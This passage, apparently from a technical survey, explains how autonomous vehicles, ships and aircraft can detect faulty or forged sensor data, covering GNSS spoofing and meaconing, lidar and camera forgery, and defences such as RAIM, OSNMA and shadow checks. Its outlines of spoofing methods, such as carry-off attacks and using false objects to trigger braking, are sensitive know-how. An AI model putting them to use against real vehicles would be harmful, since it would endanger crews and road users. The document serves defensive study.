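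The guarantees require a linear system and sensors that measure its complete state, although the experiments relaxed the second requirement. The attacker may know the system's equations and the detection method, but not the controller's settings, and cannot alter the commands. The limit on false alarms applies when attacks are intermittent, with unaltered readings in between, and the limit on missed detections applies to attacks above a certain strength. A slow bias is continuous and weak, so neither limit applies to it.

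Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, consider every constant bias that would do a given amount of harm, find the one that is hardest to detect, and choose the filter's gain to make that bias as easy to detect as possible. They measure detectability by how much the bias changes the statistical distribution of the residuals. With Gaussian noise, this measure is half the amount that the bias alone would contribute to the statistic g.

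They proved that the Kalman filter's usual gain is the best choice at the moment the attack begins. Later, another gain may be better. In the speed filter, a constant bias of 2.0 m/s contributes 16 to g when it begins, but only 0.2 five readings later, because the filter adjusts to the false readings. If the designer lowers the gain from 0.36 to 0.1, the bias contributes only 12 at first, but still contributes about 4 after five readings. The lower gain makes the speed estimate noisier, although a machine can avoid this by running a separate filter just for detection.

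Dong and Teixeira assume a known linear model, Gaussian noise, and a system that is in steady state before the attack. The designer also has to know which sensors an attacker could reach and treat the rest as secure. They demonstrate the method on a thermal system, which changes slowly and is easier to model than a car in traffic. They also assume that the attacker adds a constant bias, so the design guarantees nothing against someone who increases the bias slightly with every reading.

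## False satellite-navigation signals

Satellite navigation is the clearest practical case of false data that agree with one another. A receiver usually receives all its signals through one antenna, so a single transmitter can forge them all at once.

Each satellite broadcasts a signal that carries its orbit and the exact time of transmission. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the range, its distance from that satellite. Three ranges would be enough to fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. Its clock is cheap, however, and an error of one microsecond changes every range by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats the clock error as a fourth unknown. For each satellite i, the measured range ρᵢ should satisfy:

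ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

Here x is the receiver's position (three coordinates), sᵢ is the position of satellite i, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. There are four unknowns, so the receiver needs equations from at least four satellites. The solution gives the time as well as the position, and many ships and phone networks use that time to set their clocks.

The equation also shows that delaying all the signals equally makes the computed time wrong but leaves the position correct. For example, adding 300 metres to every range leaves x unchanged and shifts b by one microsecond.

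### A weak signal in a public format

Satellite-navigation signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and reach the ground with a power of about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A transmitter 20 kilometres away is 1,000 times closer than a satellite, so if it transmits at the same power, its signal arrives a million times stronger. The format of the civil signals is public because anyone who builds a receiver needs it. According to Hunt's *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, only military signals had security features until 2025. Aviation has been slow to adopt newer signals. Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, says that the GPS receivers built into aircraft can use only the old L1 C/A civil signal, which he calls "out of date by 15 years".

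Jamming fills the frequency band with noise until the receiver can no longer pick out the satellite signals. It is easy to notice because the receiver loses its position and the total power in the band rises. But losing the signal does not prove jamming. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), from CANSO, the air navigation industry's trade body, lists solar effects, faulty equipment and reflections among the other causes of poor reception.

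Spoofing is more dangerous than jamming because the receiver still reports a full set of satellites and a steady but false position, which other systems then use. An airline pilot told Hunt that false altitudes had set off "pull up" warnings and that displays had shown the aircraft up to a mile from its real path.

A crude attacker can transmit a forged signal stronger than the real one, or jam the receiver first so that it searches for satellites again and picks up the forged signals. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) describes a more careful method, the carry-off attack, in which the attacker synchronises the forged signals with the real ones, then slowly raises their power until the receiver follows them. The attacker can then move the position gradually. The paper cites a public catalogue of attack patterns that rates this attack as highly unlikely, because it requires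 unusual knowledge and equipment, but potentially very harmful.

An attacker can also record genuine signals and re-broadcast them, a technique called meaconing. All the signals take the same detour through the attacker's equipment, so all the measured ranges grow by the same amount. Every receiver that accepts them calculates the position of the attacker's receiving antenna instead of its own, and a time that is behind the true time. A single transmitter that simulates the signals for a fixed place has much the same effect. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) reports ships in the eastern Mediterranean whose reported positions jumped together to one small area near Queen Alia Airport in Jordan.

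### Checking the ranges against one another

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) checks for a bad range measurement by using more satellites than the receiver needs to calculate its position. With only four satellites, the four equations nearly always have a solution, even if one range is wrong by a kilometre, and the receiver has no extra measurement to check that solution against.

A receiver can calculate its position from any four satellite ranges and check the result against a fifth. If one satellite's clock has failed, the five ranges do not fit any single position, and the receiver can raise an alarm. It cannot identify the faulty satellite, because any four of the five ranges fit a position perfectly.

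Six satellites are enough to identify the one with the faulty signal. The receiver leaves out one satellite at a time, like the bank of observers described earlier, and uses the only group of five whose ranges agree. The satellites also have to be well spread across the sky, or a large error in one range may barely change the test result.

RAIM was designed to detect a rare fault in one satellite, and it fails against a forger who makes all the signals consistent. The forger picks a false position, calculates the range that a receiver there would measure to each satellite, and times the signals to match. The ranges then agree perfectly, for the reason proved in the previous section. Forging only some of the signals can be worse, because if a receiver tracks six forged signals and three genuine ones, a search for the largest group that agrees will discard the genuine ones.

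A receiver's report on its own accuracy can be wrong even without an attacker. ATSB's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* describes a ship with three GPS units, one of which began to give false positions in 2022, probably because of an antenna fault. The unit still indicated acceptable accuracy, so no alarm sounded. The chart display, the radars and the ship's tracking transmitter all took their position from that unit, and the crew were not shown how its positions compared with those from the other two.

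### Signal strength and direction

A forged signal usually has to be stronger than the real one to capture the receiver. Receivers already measure the strength of each signal relative to the background noise, so software can watch for a sudden rise. It can also check whether the signals from all the satellites have become unusually similar in strength, since a satellite low on the horizon normally comes in weaker than one overhead. These checks rely on the assumption that the forger cannot control the power at the victim's antenna. That is reasonable for a crude transmitter covering a whole region, but someone who follows a vehicle and raises the power slowly may go undetected.

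Turning the antenna gives a stronger test. An antenna receives better from some directions than others, so when a drone banks, signals from different parts of the sky should change in strength by different amounts, while forged signals from one transmitter rise and fall together. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) compares the two patterns, using real satellites outdoors and a signal generator inside a shielded enclosure. The enclosure keeps the forged signals from escaping, but it also blocks the genuine signals that a receiver would pick up in an actual attack.

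With two antennas, a receiver can measure direction without turning. A signal that arrives at an angle reaches one antenna slightly before the other, which shifts the phase of its wave:

phase difference = 360° × (d / λ) × cos θ

Here d is the distance between the antennas, λ is the wavelength (19 centimetres for the main civil signal) and θ is the angle between the signal's direction and the line through the antennas. The table uses antennas half a wavelength apart and a forger's transmitter at 60 degrees.

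| Satellite | True angle | Phase difference, genuine signal | Phase difference, forged signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30° | 156° | 90° |
| B | 60° | 90° | 90° |
| C | 90° | 0° | 90° |
| D | 120° | −90° | 90° |

Four satellites in different parts of the sky cannot all produce the same phase difference between a receiver's antennas, so identical phase differences reveal a forgery however well the ranges agree. This check is among the hardest to defeat, but it assumes that the forged signals come from one place. An attacker with several transmitters in different places could defeat it, at much greater cost. Reflections from buildings can make the measured angles less accurate, and a small drone may not have room for extra antennas. An antenna array can also reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jammer, so it helps against both jamming and forged signals.

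A long ship can detect forged signals more simply with two ordinary receivers, one at the bow and one at the stern. If both follow forged signals from the same transmitter, they report nearly the same position, although they are hundreds of metres apart.

### The receiver's clock

Every position fix includes an estimate of the receiver's clock error, and software can check whether that error changes plausibly. Even a cheap quartz clock drifts fairly steadily from one second to the next. If forged signals are 10 microseconds out of step with the real ones, they make the calculated clock error jump by 10 microseconds, which would not happen with a working clock and real signals.

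Re-broadcast signals always arrive late. A radio signal takes 10 microseconds to travel 3 kilometres, so a re-broadcast from that distance makes the receiver's time at least 10 microseconds late, and any delay in the equipment adds to this. Movement can also help reveal a re-broadcast. If a car drives directly away from the transmitter at 30 m/s, the delay common to all the signals grows by 0.1 microseconds every second, and the receiver registers this as clock drift. The apparent drift disappears when the car stops. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of countermeasures, cites work that detects forgery from clock drift using only one signal.

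The clock check needs a history of good data, so it cannot help a receiver that someone switches on inside a spoofed area. A sudden change in temperature can make a cheap clock drift and cause a false alarm. An attacker who synchronises carefully and then shifts the time slowly can stay within the tolerance, as a slowly drifting sensor can.

### Other sensors and maps

Inertial sensors do not use radio signals, so forged satellite signals cannot affect them. If the receiver's reported position jumps by 500 metres in a second while the accelerometer records smooth driving, the receiver is almost certainly wrong. This comparison becomes less reliable over time because accelerometer errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of half that value times the square of the time in seconds, which is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. If an attacker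 shifts the reported position with the same small acceleration, the discrepancy may look like ordinary sensor bias throughout.

Comparing satellite positions with inertial estimates also fails if false satellite data has already altered those estimates. Most navigation filters use satellite data to correct their inertial estimates, so a machine has to keep at least one estimate free of those corrections for the check. Clocks and some radar equipment on ships can also depend on GPS, as the Austin laboratory points out, so they may not provide an independent check.

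On land, positions from wireless networks can limit the error that builds up in inertial navigation. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) combines the two. Its tests included receivers on vehicles travelling at up to 90 km/h at Jammertest 2024, an event in Norway where the organisers transmit real jamming and spoofing signals. The researchers counted a satellite position as an attack only if it was more than 10 metres from the true position. Smaller errors can still put a car in the wrong lane, so a good score on this test would not show that the method protects lane-keeping.

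An autonomous system can compare what its cameras and radar detect with a map. If a bridge, a lighthouse or a row of shopfronts is in the wrong place, the reported position is false. Shifting the position slowly does not help the forger, because the map does not drift. The method needs an up-to-date map and visible landmarks, so it is little use in fog or in the open ocean. Checking only whether a position is possible catches much less. In Raymaker and colleagues' study of ship tracks, only 3 per cent of the anomalies came from ships that appeared to be on land. Nearly all the rest came from impossible speeds and jumps.

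### Signed satellite messages

Europe's Galileo system now lets receivers check that a navigation message came from its satellites. The service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), works roughly like this:

1. The satellite uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from its message, and broadcasts both the message and the tag.
2. Some 30 seconds later, it broadcasts the key.
3. The receiver recalculates the tag. If the two match, the message is genuine, because no outsider had the key when the tag arrived.
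4. The receiver runs the key through a one-way function, which should give the previous key in the chain. The chain leads back to a key that Galileo has digitally signed.

The receiver must already know the time to within a fraction of a minute. Otherwise a forger could take a key that Galileo has already published and use it to tag a false message.

OSNMA has been operational since 24 July 2025. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that several manufacturers have built it into professional receivers. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph (the device that records driving times) with OSNMA. The European Space Agency's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that receivers with OSNMA told genuine messages from altered ones in earlier editions of Jammertest. The agency gives no detection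 or false alarm rate, so the result shows that the method works outdoors but not how reliably.

OSNMA's main weakness is that it authenticates the contents of the message but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate range. A re-broadcast signal carries a genuine message with a valid tag, so the receiver will accept it unless another check detects the delay. The Service Centre says that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing or jamming. EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* explains that it does make forgery harder, because a forger can no longer predict the whole signal in advance. OSNMA covers only Galileo's data for now, although the EU plans to add authentication for GPS data.

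A second Galileo service will authenticate the part of the signal that receivers use to measure range. Galileo is encrypting the code on one of its signals, and a receiver will record that signal before it gets the means to recognise the code, so a forger cannot generate the code ahead of time. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, tests began on 3 December 2025 and encryption should cover the whole constellation within 2026. Someone could still copy and rebroadcast the complete signal, and a receiver would need a trustworthy clock to notice that the copy was late.

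### How common is the interference?

CANSO reports that incidents worldwide rose from about 300 a day in January 2024 to more than 3,000 a day in August. Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* cites a UN Institute for Disarmament Research estimate that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500 per cent over the same period. Both estimates show an increase, but they clearly measure different things.

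Raymaker and colleagues made the most systematic count of false signals at sea. Ships above a certain size must continuously broadcast their position, normally taken from GPS, through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The researchers took these broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025 and predicted each ship's path with a Kalman filter. They flagged a report if it was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. They counted an episode only when at least 70 per cent of a ship's reports in a 30-minute window were flagged. They then looked for places where many ships had episodes at the same time, since a faulty transmitter or a dishonest crew affects only one ship.

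The study found 31 such zones, with the evidence of spoofing judged strong in 22. Outside reports or documented events supported the finding for 13 of these. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the method typically flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of ships and never more than 1 per cent. This is a good false alarm rate, but the share of attacks the method caught is unknown because nobody knows the ships' true positions. The method misses position shifts of less than 5 kilometres, which a careful attacker would choose.

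The evidence for spoofing is uncertain in some of the nine zones without outside support. In the Gulf of Mexico, nearly 200 ships seemed to jump on 31 December 2024, all either north–south or east–west. Raymaker and colleagues consider this a sign of spoofing, but a data fault that corrupts one coordinate at a time could also cause such jumps. However, they found the same jumps in a separate public feed, which makes an error in one database less likely.

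The largest recent event came on 28 February 2026, the day of the first US and Israeli strikes in the Iran war. Interference disrupted the navigation of more than 1,100 commercial ships in Emirati, Qatari, Omani and Iranian waters, according to the shipping intelligence firm Windward, cited by Hunt. Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 1,735 events on only 655 vessels up to 3 March, so the two firms must have used different definitions or coverage. Some ships appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant.

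Counts of affected aircraft vary even more for the interference over the North Sea on 9 November 2026, which lasted about 20 minutes. The tracking site GPSwise counted around 50, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). John Wiseman, an analyst who maps such events, first counted about 80, according to UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026). His company, Hexbird, counted 140 in a later analysis, according to Dagens PS's *140 flyg tappade GPS över Nordsjön*.

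Seven of the aircraft were approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where the interference disrupted satellite-based landing procedures. They landed safely using other navigation systems and help from controllers. Dutch air traffic control thinks jamming is the likely cause, and the Dutch regulator is investigating. A convoy of Russian cargo ships with a naval escort was in the area, and a former British naval officer has blamed the escort. Wiseman says he can neither confirm nor rule out any particular culprit from his data.

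### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Many accounts state as fact that spoofing caused the grounding, but the evidence comes mainly from companies that analyse ship-tracking data. One of them, Windward, found a jump in the ship's reported position that was consistent with spoofing, and another, Pole Star Global, agreed. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the operator, MSC, had not confirmed this. No official casualty report appears to be public.

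The type of attack is unclear in some accounts. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, quotes a Pole Star executive who calls the attack jamming but describes fake signals that the receiver accepted as genuine, which is spoofing. Schuler also reports that, the day before the MSC Antonia ran aground, a British maritime security centre publicised several reports it had received of GPS interference in the Red Sea.

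Raymaker and colleagues provide the best evidence that the false positions came from an outside source. In January 2025, the bulk carrier Charmous and at least 11 other ships near Port Sudan appeared to jump onto straight false tracks. The latitude matched that of the Antonia's false track to five decimal places of a degree, or about one metre. Such a close match is hard to explain by a fault on one ship.

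That makes spoofing very likely, but it does not establish why the ship hit the shoal. A false position on the tracking record does not show which instruments the crew were using or whether they checked the radar. ATSB could answer those questions in the Rosco Poplar case because it investigated the bridge as well as the GPS unit. It found that the pilot and crew had relied on GPS alone.

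## Degraded and forged camera, lidar and radar data

A Kalman filter can predict a car's next speed reading to within a fraction of a metre per second, but no comparable prediction exists for the next camera image. A 2,448 by 2,048 camera delivers about five million pixels per frame, and thousands of them change at once when a cyclist comes round a corner, even though the image is still accurate. A lidar's next point cloud likewise depends on what the laser hits. Neither sensor has a single expected value to subtract from its reading, so a monitor can't compute a simple residual.

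Some monitors measure a general property of the data, such as the sharpness of an image, and compare it with its usual range. This mainly detects degradation caused by dirt, weather and ageing parts. A forged scene can be sharp and complete, so detecting one usually requires checking whether the objects in it are consistent with other sensors, earlier frames and the laws of physics.

### Blur, dirt and glare

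One common measure of sharpness uses the differences between neighbouring pixels. For each pixel, software adds the brightness of the pixels on either side and subtracts twice the pixel's own brightness. It then averages the squares of the results. (The full version also uses the pixels above and below.) Here are six pixels across the edge of a white road marking:

| Image | Brightness | Results for the middle four pixels | Average square |
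|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 20, 20, 20, 200, 200, 200 | 0, 180, −180, 0 | 16,200 |
| Blurred | 20, 50, 90, 130, 170, 200 | 10, 0, 0, −10 | 50 |

The score also depends on the scene, so a clean camera facing a blank wall gets a low score. Electronic noise raises the score of a bad image. A drop in the score is stronger evidence of a camera problem if it lasts while the scenery changes, or if a second camera with an overlapping view stays sharp.

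Dirt on the lens stays in the same part of the image while the rest of the scene moves. Software can mark the pixels that barely change over several seconds of driving and report their share of the image as the blocked area. The software has to exclude the car's own bonnet, and a clear sky can cause false alarms.

The size of the blocked area is a poor measure of the danger. For a camera with an 81-degree horizontal field of view, a car 100 metres ahead takes up about 26 by 22 pixels, or 0.01 per cent of the image. A speck of dust on the image sensor could hide it. A monitor should therefore give more weight to blockages in the part of the image where distant traffic appears.

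Software can detect glare by counting the pixels at maximum brightness. Headlamps cause a few of these every night, but a large block of them means the camera has recorded no detail in that area. Fog reduces contrast, the difference between the light and dark parts of the image. A frozen camera is easier to detect than a frozen speed sensor, because noise makes two real images differ slightly even when nothing moves.

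### Missing lidar points and radar ghosts

Point density is the number of lidar points in a given area or direction. It falls with the square of distance because the laser beams spread apart. The table is for a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, seen from behind by a lidar with steps of 0.2 degrees horizontally and 0.1 degrees vertically. The last column is for fog with a visibility of 200 metres.

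| Distance (m) | Points on the car in clear air | Strength of each return in fog, compared with clear air |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,100 | 46% |
| 50 | 180 | 14% |
| 100 | 44 | 2% |

The fog column uses a formula from Possenti and colleagues' fault injection toolkit. A return from distance r keeps a fraction exp(−2σr) of its strength, where σ is 3.912 divided by the visibility and the factor of 2 accounts for the light crossing the fog twice. Possenti and colleagues use the formula to set the severity of simulated fog and do not claim that it predicts a real lidar's range.

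A monitor can compare the number and strength of lidar returns with the normal values for each distance. A drop in either can have several causes. An ageing laser weakens returns in every direction, whereas mud on the window leaves a gap that always points the same way from the car. A wet road can send back so little laser light that the ground disappears from the point cloud, even though the lidar is working properly. Comparing the lidar with the camera helps identify the cause, since fog also reduces the camera's contrast, while an ageing laser affects only the lidar.

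Radar can show a ghost car when its radio waves reach a real car by bouncing off a metal barrier. The longer path makes the ghost appear on the far side of the barrier, moving in step with the real car. Software can look for this mirror-image motion, or check whether a map shows a road at the ghost's position. A failing antenna is harder to notice. If a quarter of its elements fail, the toolkit's formula gives a loss of 2.5 decibels, or 44 per cent of the echo's power, but the radar still detects nearby cars normally.

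### Sensors that point the wrong way or run late

If a camera turns by half a degree on its mount, an object 50 metres away appears 44 centimetres to the side of its true position, nearly the width of a pedestrian. Software can measure the misalignment by projecting the lidar points into the camera image. The edges of objects in the point cloud should fall on edges in the image, and the average gap between them is the alignment error. For the camera described above, a half-degree turn shifts objects near the centre of the image by about 12 pixels.

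Unsynchronized clocks also separate the camera and lidar edges, because a late lidar scan shows each object where it was a moment earlier. Movement helps distinguish a timing error from a turned camera. A timing error produces no gap when the car and everything around it are still, and the gap grows with speed. The gap from a turned camera is there even at a standstill and doesn't depend on speed.

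Long delays in lidar data can make a detection program miss objects. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) delayed lidar data by one second before feeding them to BEVFusion, a widely used program that combines camera and lidar data to detect objects. The program put some objects in the wrong place and missed others, including a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Earlier studies had mostly tested delays of up to half a second.

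### How much detection accuracy is lost?

A corruption benchmark takes a standard set of driving data, adds artificial blur, snow, noise or other damage, and measures how many objects a detector still finds correctly. An early example is *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, which Claudio Michaelis and colleagues published in 2019. Standard detectors kept 30 to 60 per cent of their original accuracy on the corrupted images. Training on images with altered textures recovered part of the lost accuracy.

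In 2023, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues extended the idea to three-dimensional detection, testing detectors on 27 kinds of corruption to camera and lidar data. Camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images, while those that combined cameras with lidar were more robust. Motion-related corruptions caused the largest drops in performance, which is consistent with the effect of delayed sensor data on a moving car.

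The detectors in the 2019 study are now old, so its percentages are a poor guide to how much performance a current car's detector would lose. The study still shows that a detector can score well on clean data and poorly on degraded data. An average score across conditions can also hide the cases that matter most, because a detector may work well in light rain and fail completely in low sun.

### Injecting faults on purpose

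Public driving datasets contain plenty of bad weather but few labelled examples of failing hardware, wrong calibration or firmware errors. Possenti and colleagues built their toolkit to fill that gap. Its 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) each add the symptoms of a fault to recorded data. Faults that vary in strength have four severity levels, from mild to extreme.

The toolkit inserts a fault for a run of consecutive frames and labels every frame with the fault, its severity and the part of the sensor affected. A tester can therefore measure the share of faults caught and the detection delay for each kind of fault. Faults that develop slowly, such as an ageing laser, can worsen from mild to extreme during the recording. A crack in a lens keeps the same shape in every frame, whereas transient disturbances change from frame to frame. Anyone with the original recording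 and the saved settings can reproduce the damaged version exactly.

Synthetic faults have limits, most of which Possenti and colleagues acknowledge. The routines copy the symptoms of faults without simulating the physics behind them. Nobody has yet calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors, so a detector that copes with "severe" synthetic laser ageing may still fail on a severely aged laser. Each frame receives at most one routine, so separate faults occur together only where a routine combines them. Possenti and colleagues say that results show how sensitive a system is and should not be used as safety figures.

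The toolkit leaves two data fields undefined in every false lidar point it adds, so that researchers can find those points later. A detector trained on this output could get a perfect score by looking for the undefined fields, so testers should fill them with realistic values before training.

### Fusion can hide a bad sensor

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one picture of the scene, often giving less weight to a sensor whose data look poor. This can keep a car driving safely when one sensor degrades, but it can also hide the degradation. If an ageing lidar no longer detects cars beyond 40 metres, the camera and radar may still detect them, so the fused picture looks normal. If low sun then blinds the camera, only the radar can still detect those cars.

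Fusion alone does not identify which sensor is faulty, so diagnosis has to be a separate step. Possenti and colleagues describe a method by Jin and colleagues that assumes the radar is working correctly and uses it as a reference to classify faults in the camera and lidar. That assumption is reasonable in fog, but not after a collision that has knocked every sensor on the front bumper.

Reducing a sensor's weight in fusion does not fix every fault. If the camera has turned on its mount, its images are as clear as before, but the software needs to correct the angle. Some combined faults also resemble ordinary scenery. For example, a lidar with an unsteady scanner in fog has shifting blind spots that are hard to distinguish from real gaps between objects. A car should therefore record a diagnosis for its mechanics even when fusion is compensating for the fault.

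### Forged scenes and agreement between sensors

An attacker can forge part of a scene without touching the car. Timed laser pulses can add false points to a lidar's data, a projector can put a picture of a person on the road, and a printed pattern on a real object can make a detector misread it. Attackers can also make a real object disappear from the detector's output. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on such attacks and defences against them.

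The simplest check compares data from different types of sensor. If the lidar detects a car 20 metres ahead in daylight and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is wrong. The check cannot work where only one sensor covers the area. Disagreement also does not prove an attack, because at night a camera can miss a dark car that radar detects easily.

An attacker may also exploit what each sensor measures badly, because agreement between two sensors is strong evidence only about quantities that both measure well. In 2022, Spencer Hallyburton and colleagues studied false lidar points placed along the camera's line of sight to a real object. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so its image still seemed to agree with lidar data that put an object at the wrong distance. All eight perception programs they tested were vulnerable, including those that combined camera and lidar,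 and existing defences against false lidar points did not detect the attack.

### Agreement over time

Real objects move continuously and in ways that suit what they are. *That Person Moves Like A Car* presents PercepGuard, which compares an object's track with the class the detector assigned it. If the detector labels something a pedestrian but its track looks like a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It also uses the autonomous vehicle's own speed, which makes it harder for an attacker to design a false object that passes the check. Against attackers who knew about the defence, it caught 99 per cent of attacks with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

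The detection rate is strong, but the false alarm rate is high for daily use. If that rate applies to each tracked object, a car that passes 200 road users in an hour would raise about 10 false alarms. PercepGuard's output would be safer as one piece of evidence among several than as a reason to brake on its own.

PhyScout checks the whole scene, including the car's own position. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, start from the observation that people notice at once when an obstacle vanishes or the surroundings jump. Their software looks for such conflicts in four steps:

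1. It finds distinctive points in each camera image, such as the corner of a window.
2. It uses several images to calculate where those points are in three dimensions.
3. It predicts where they should appear in the current image, given the movement that the driving software has estimated.
4. It compares the prediction with the actual image and averages the errors.

The average error works much like a residual. If a forged satellite signal moves the car's estimated position 1 metre sideways, the predicted position of a point 20 metres ahead should shift by about 70 pixels in the camera described earlier, while the point in the real image stays where it was. But a drift of 1 centimetre per frame would move the prediction by only 0.7 pixels, so catching slow drift requires comparing images further apart in time.

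PhyScout has a separate test for each kind of conflict, including obstacles that appear or vanish and labels that flicker from one frame to the next. Xu and colleagues tested it in a simulator, on recorded data and on a real vehicle. They report that it detected every spoofing attack they tried in less than 100 milliseconds, using one ordinary processor and no graphics chip. This speed is useful because, they say, methods that compare the camera with other sensors can take several hundred milliseconds. A perfect detection rate on a chosen set of attacks is weaker evidence than it seems because, as discussed earlier, attackers can adapt. PhyScout also depends on the camera, so darkness or a dirty lens would leave it with few points to match.

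*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines evidence about objects with evidence about how they relate to one another. It represents the scene as a graph whose nodes are objects and whose links join related objects within a frame and across time. It then evaluates the scene as a whole, so it may reject a label that fits an object's appearance but not its movement or surroundings. Tests on datasets and real drives supported the method, including against adaptive attacks. The extra reasoning takes computing time, so Yu and colleagues had to run parts of it in parallel to process data fast enough for driving.

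### A solid object must cast a shadow

Lidar light cannot pass through a car, so the lidar should record no points in the region hidden behind one. If a lidar is mounted 2 metres above the road and a car 1.5 metres high is 10 metres away, the beam that just clears the roof reaches the road 10 × 2 / (2 − 1.5) = 40 metres from the sensor. The road behind the car should have no points out to that distance. If the lidar records the road surface there, its light has passed through the space the car supposedly occupies.

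*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) detects false objects in lidar data by checking their shadows, the regions behind objects that the laser can't reach. It traces rays from the lidar past each detected object to work out where the shadow should be, then examines any points inside that region. Some of these points can be genuine, because a taller object behind the detected one may rise above the shadow and appear inside it in the software's top-down view. An attacker can also add false points to a real car's shadow to make the car look fake. If a shadow fails the check, a second program therefore classifies the object as either false or real with a tampered shadow. Without this step, the defence could make a car ignore a real obstacle.

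Shadows can reveal hidden objects as well, because an attacker who hides a car from the detector may leave its shadow in the point cloud. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau and Demetriou (2022) search the point cloud for these empty regions and trace each one back to the obstacle that caused it. They report high accuracy in matching shadows to objects and estimating the distance to an obstacle. A wet road could cause errors in both methods, since missing ground points look like a shadow.

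Point density provides another physical check. In the earlier example, a car 20 metres away should produce about 1,100 points. If the detector reports a car at that distance from only 60 points, the detection is suspicious unless something in front is hiding the rest of the car.

These checks rely on the box that the detector draws around an object, and a poor box puts the expected shadow in the wrong place. *ADoPT*, by Cho, Cao and colleagues, instead estimates how the points themselves move from one frame to the next, then looks for clusters made up entirely of points that do not fit this motion.

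### From a false object to a false manoeuvre

A sensor error does harm only if it changes what the car does. Zhang and colleagues trace how an error passes through fusion, tracking, prediction and planning, and they find that many published attacks would probably fail at one of these stages. Fusion can stop an attack because an object missing from the lidar data may still be visible to the camera. Yet of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in their survey, researchers had tested only four against a system with sensor fusion.

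The error also has to last for multiple frames. Tracking software follows objects from frame to frame and tolerates an occasional missed detection, so hiding a car in a single frame has little effect. A false obstacle likewise has to persist before the planner treats it as real. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack on trajectory prediction that was much harder to sustain for six frames than for one.

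A false object usually has to be close to make a car brake hard, but close objects are the hardest to forge because they produce the most points. At 5 metres, the car in the earlier table would produce over 17,000. Newer lidars also vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable signature, so an attacker's pulses are less likely to match. Zhang and colleagues conclude that forging an object within 5 metres remains difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors, though they note that attacks on newer lidars exist.

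An attacker can overcome the distance limit by exploiting the software's motion prediction. If a false car 40 metres ahead in the next lane appears to drift towards the vehicle's lane at 1 m/s, the software may predict that it will be in that lane three seconds later, and the planner may brake hard to avoid it, even though the false car appears to pose no immediate danger. The attacker must still keep the false object moving convincingly over many frames, but Zhang and colleagues consider this feasible with existing techniques.

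Small errors can also cause missing or wrong predictions of how other vehicles will move. In a test on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's track and started a new one for the motorcycle, so the software lost the car's history and could not predict its path. In another test, an error of less than 1 metre in the self-driving car's estimate of its own position led the software to predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

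Simplified tests leave out details that determine whether this happens in a real car. Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, smooths the tracks of objects before predicting their motion, and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. A published attack that made a parked car seem about to pull out would therefore fail against it. The survey's analysis is qualitative, and it may not apply to end-to-end designs because it covers only systems with separate stages.

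Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured what happens when false information reaches the planner. They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, and altered the objects reported to the control software in 9,661 of them. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and a drift in angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision.

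A car that stops at a junction for a phantom object may be in the path of cross traffic. The result for phantom objects is important because engineers often treat a false obstacle as the safer mistake, one that causes only an unnecessary stop. The simulations cover only one kind of junction, so the ranking of errors could be different on a motorway, where a phantom object might instead cause a rear-end collision.

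## Genuine inputs unlike the training data

Developers only have good evidence that a learned model's answers are correct when the input resembles its training examples. An out-of-distribution input, such as the overturned lorry mentioned earlier, does not resemble those examples, even if it is accurate.

Accuracy and familiarity are separate properties. The table gives an example of each combination for a camera and a model that detects vehicles.

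| | Familiar to the model | Unfamiliar to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | A clear image of a lorry driving along a motorway | A clear image of an overturned lorry |
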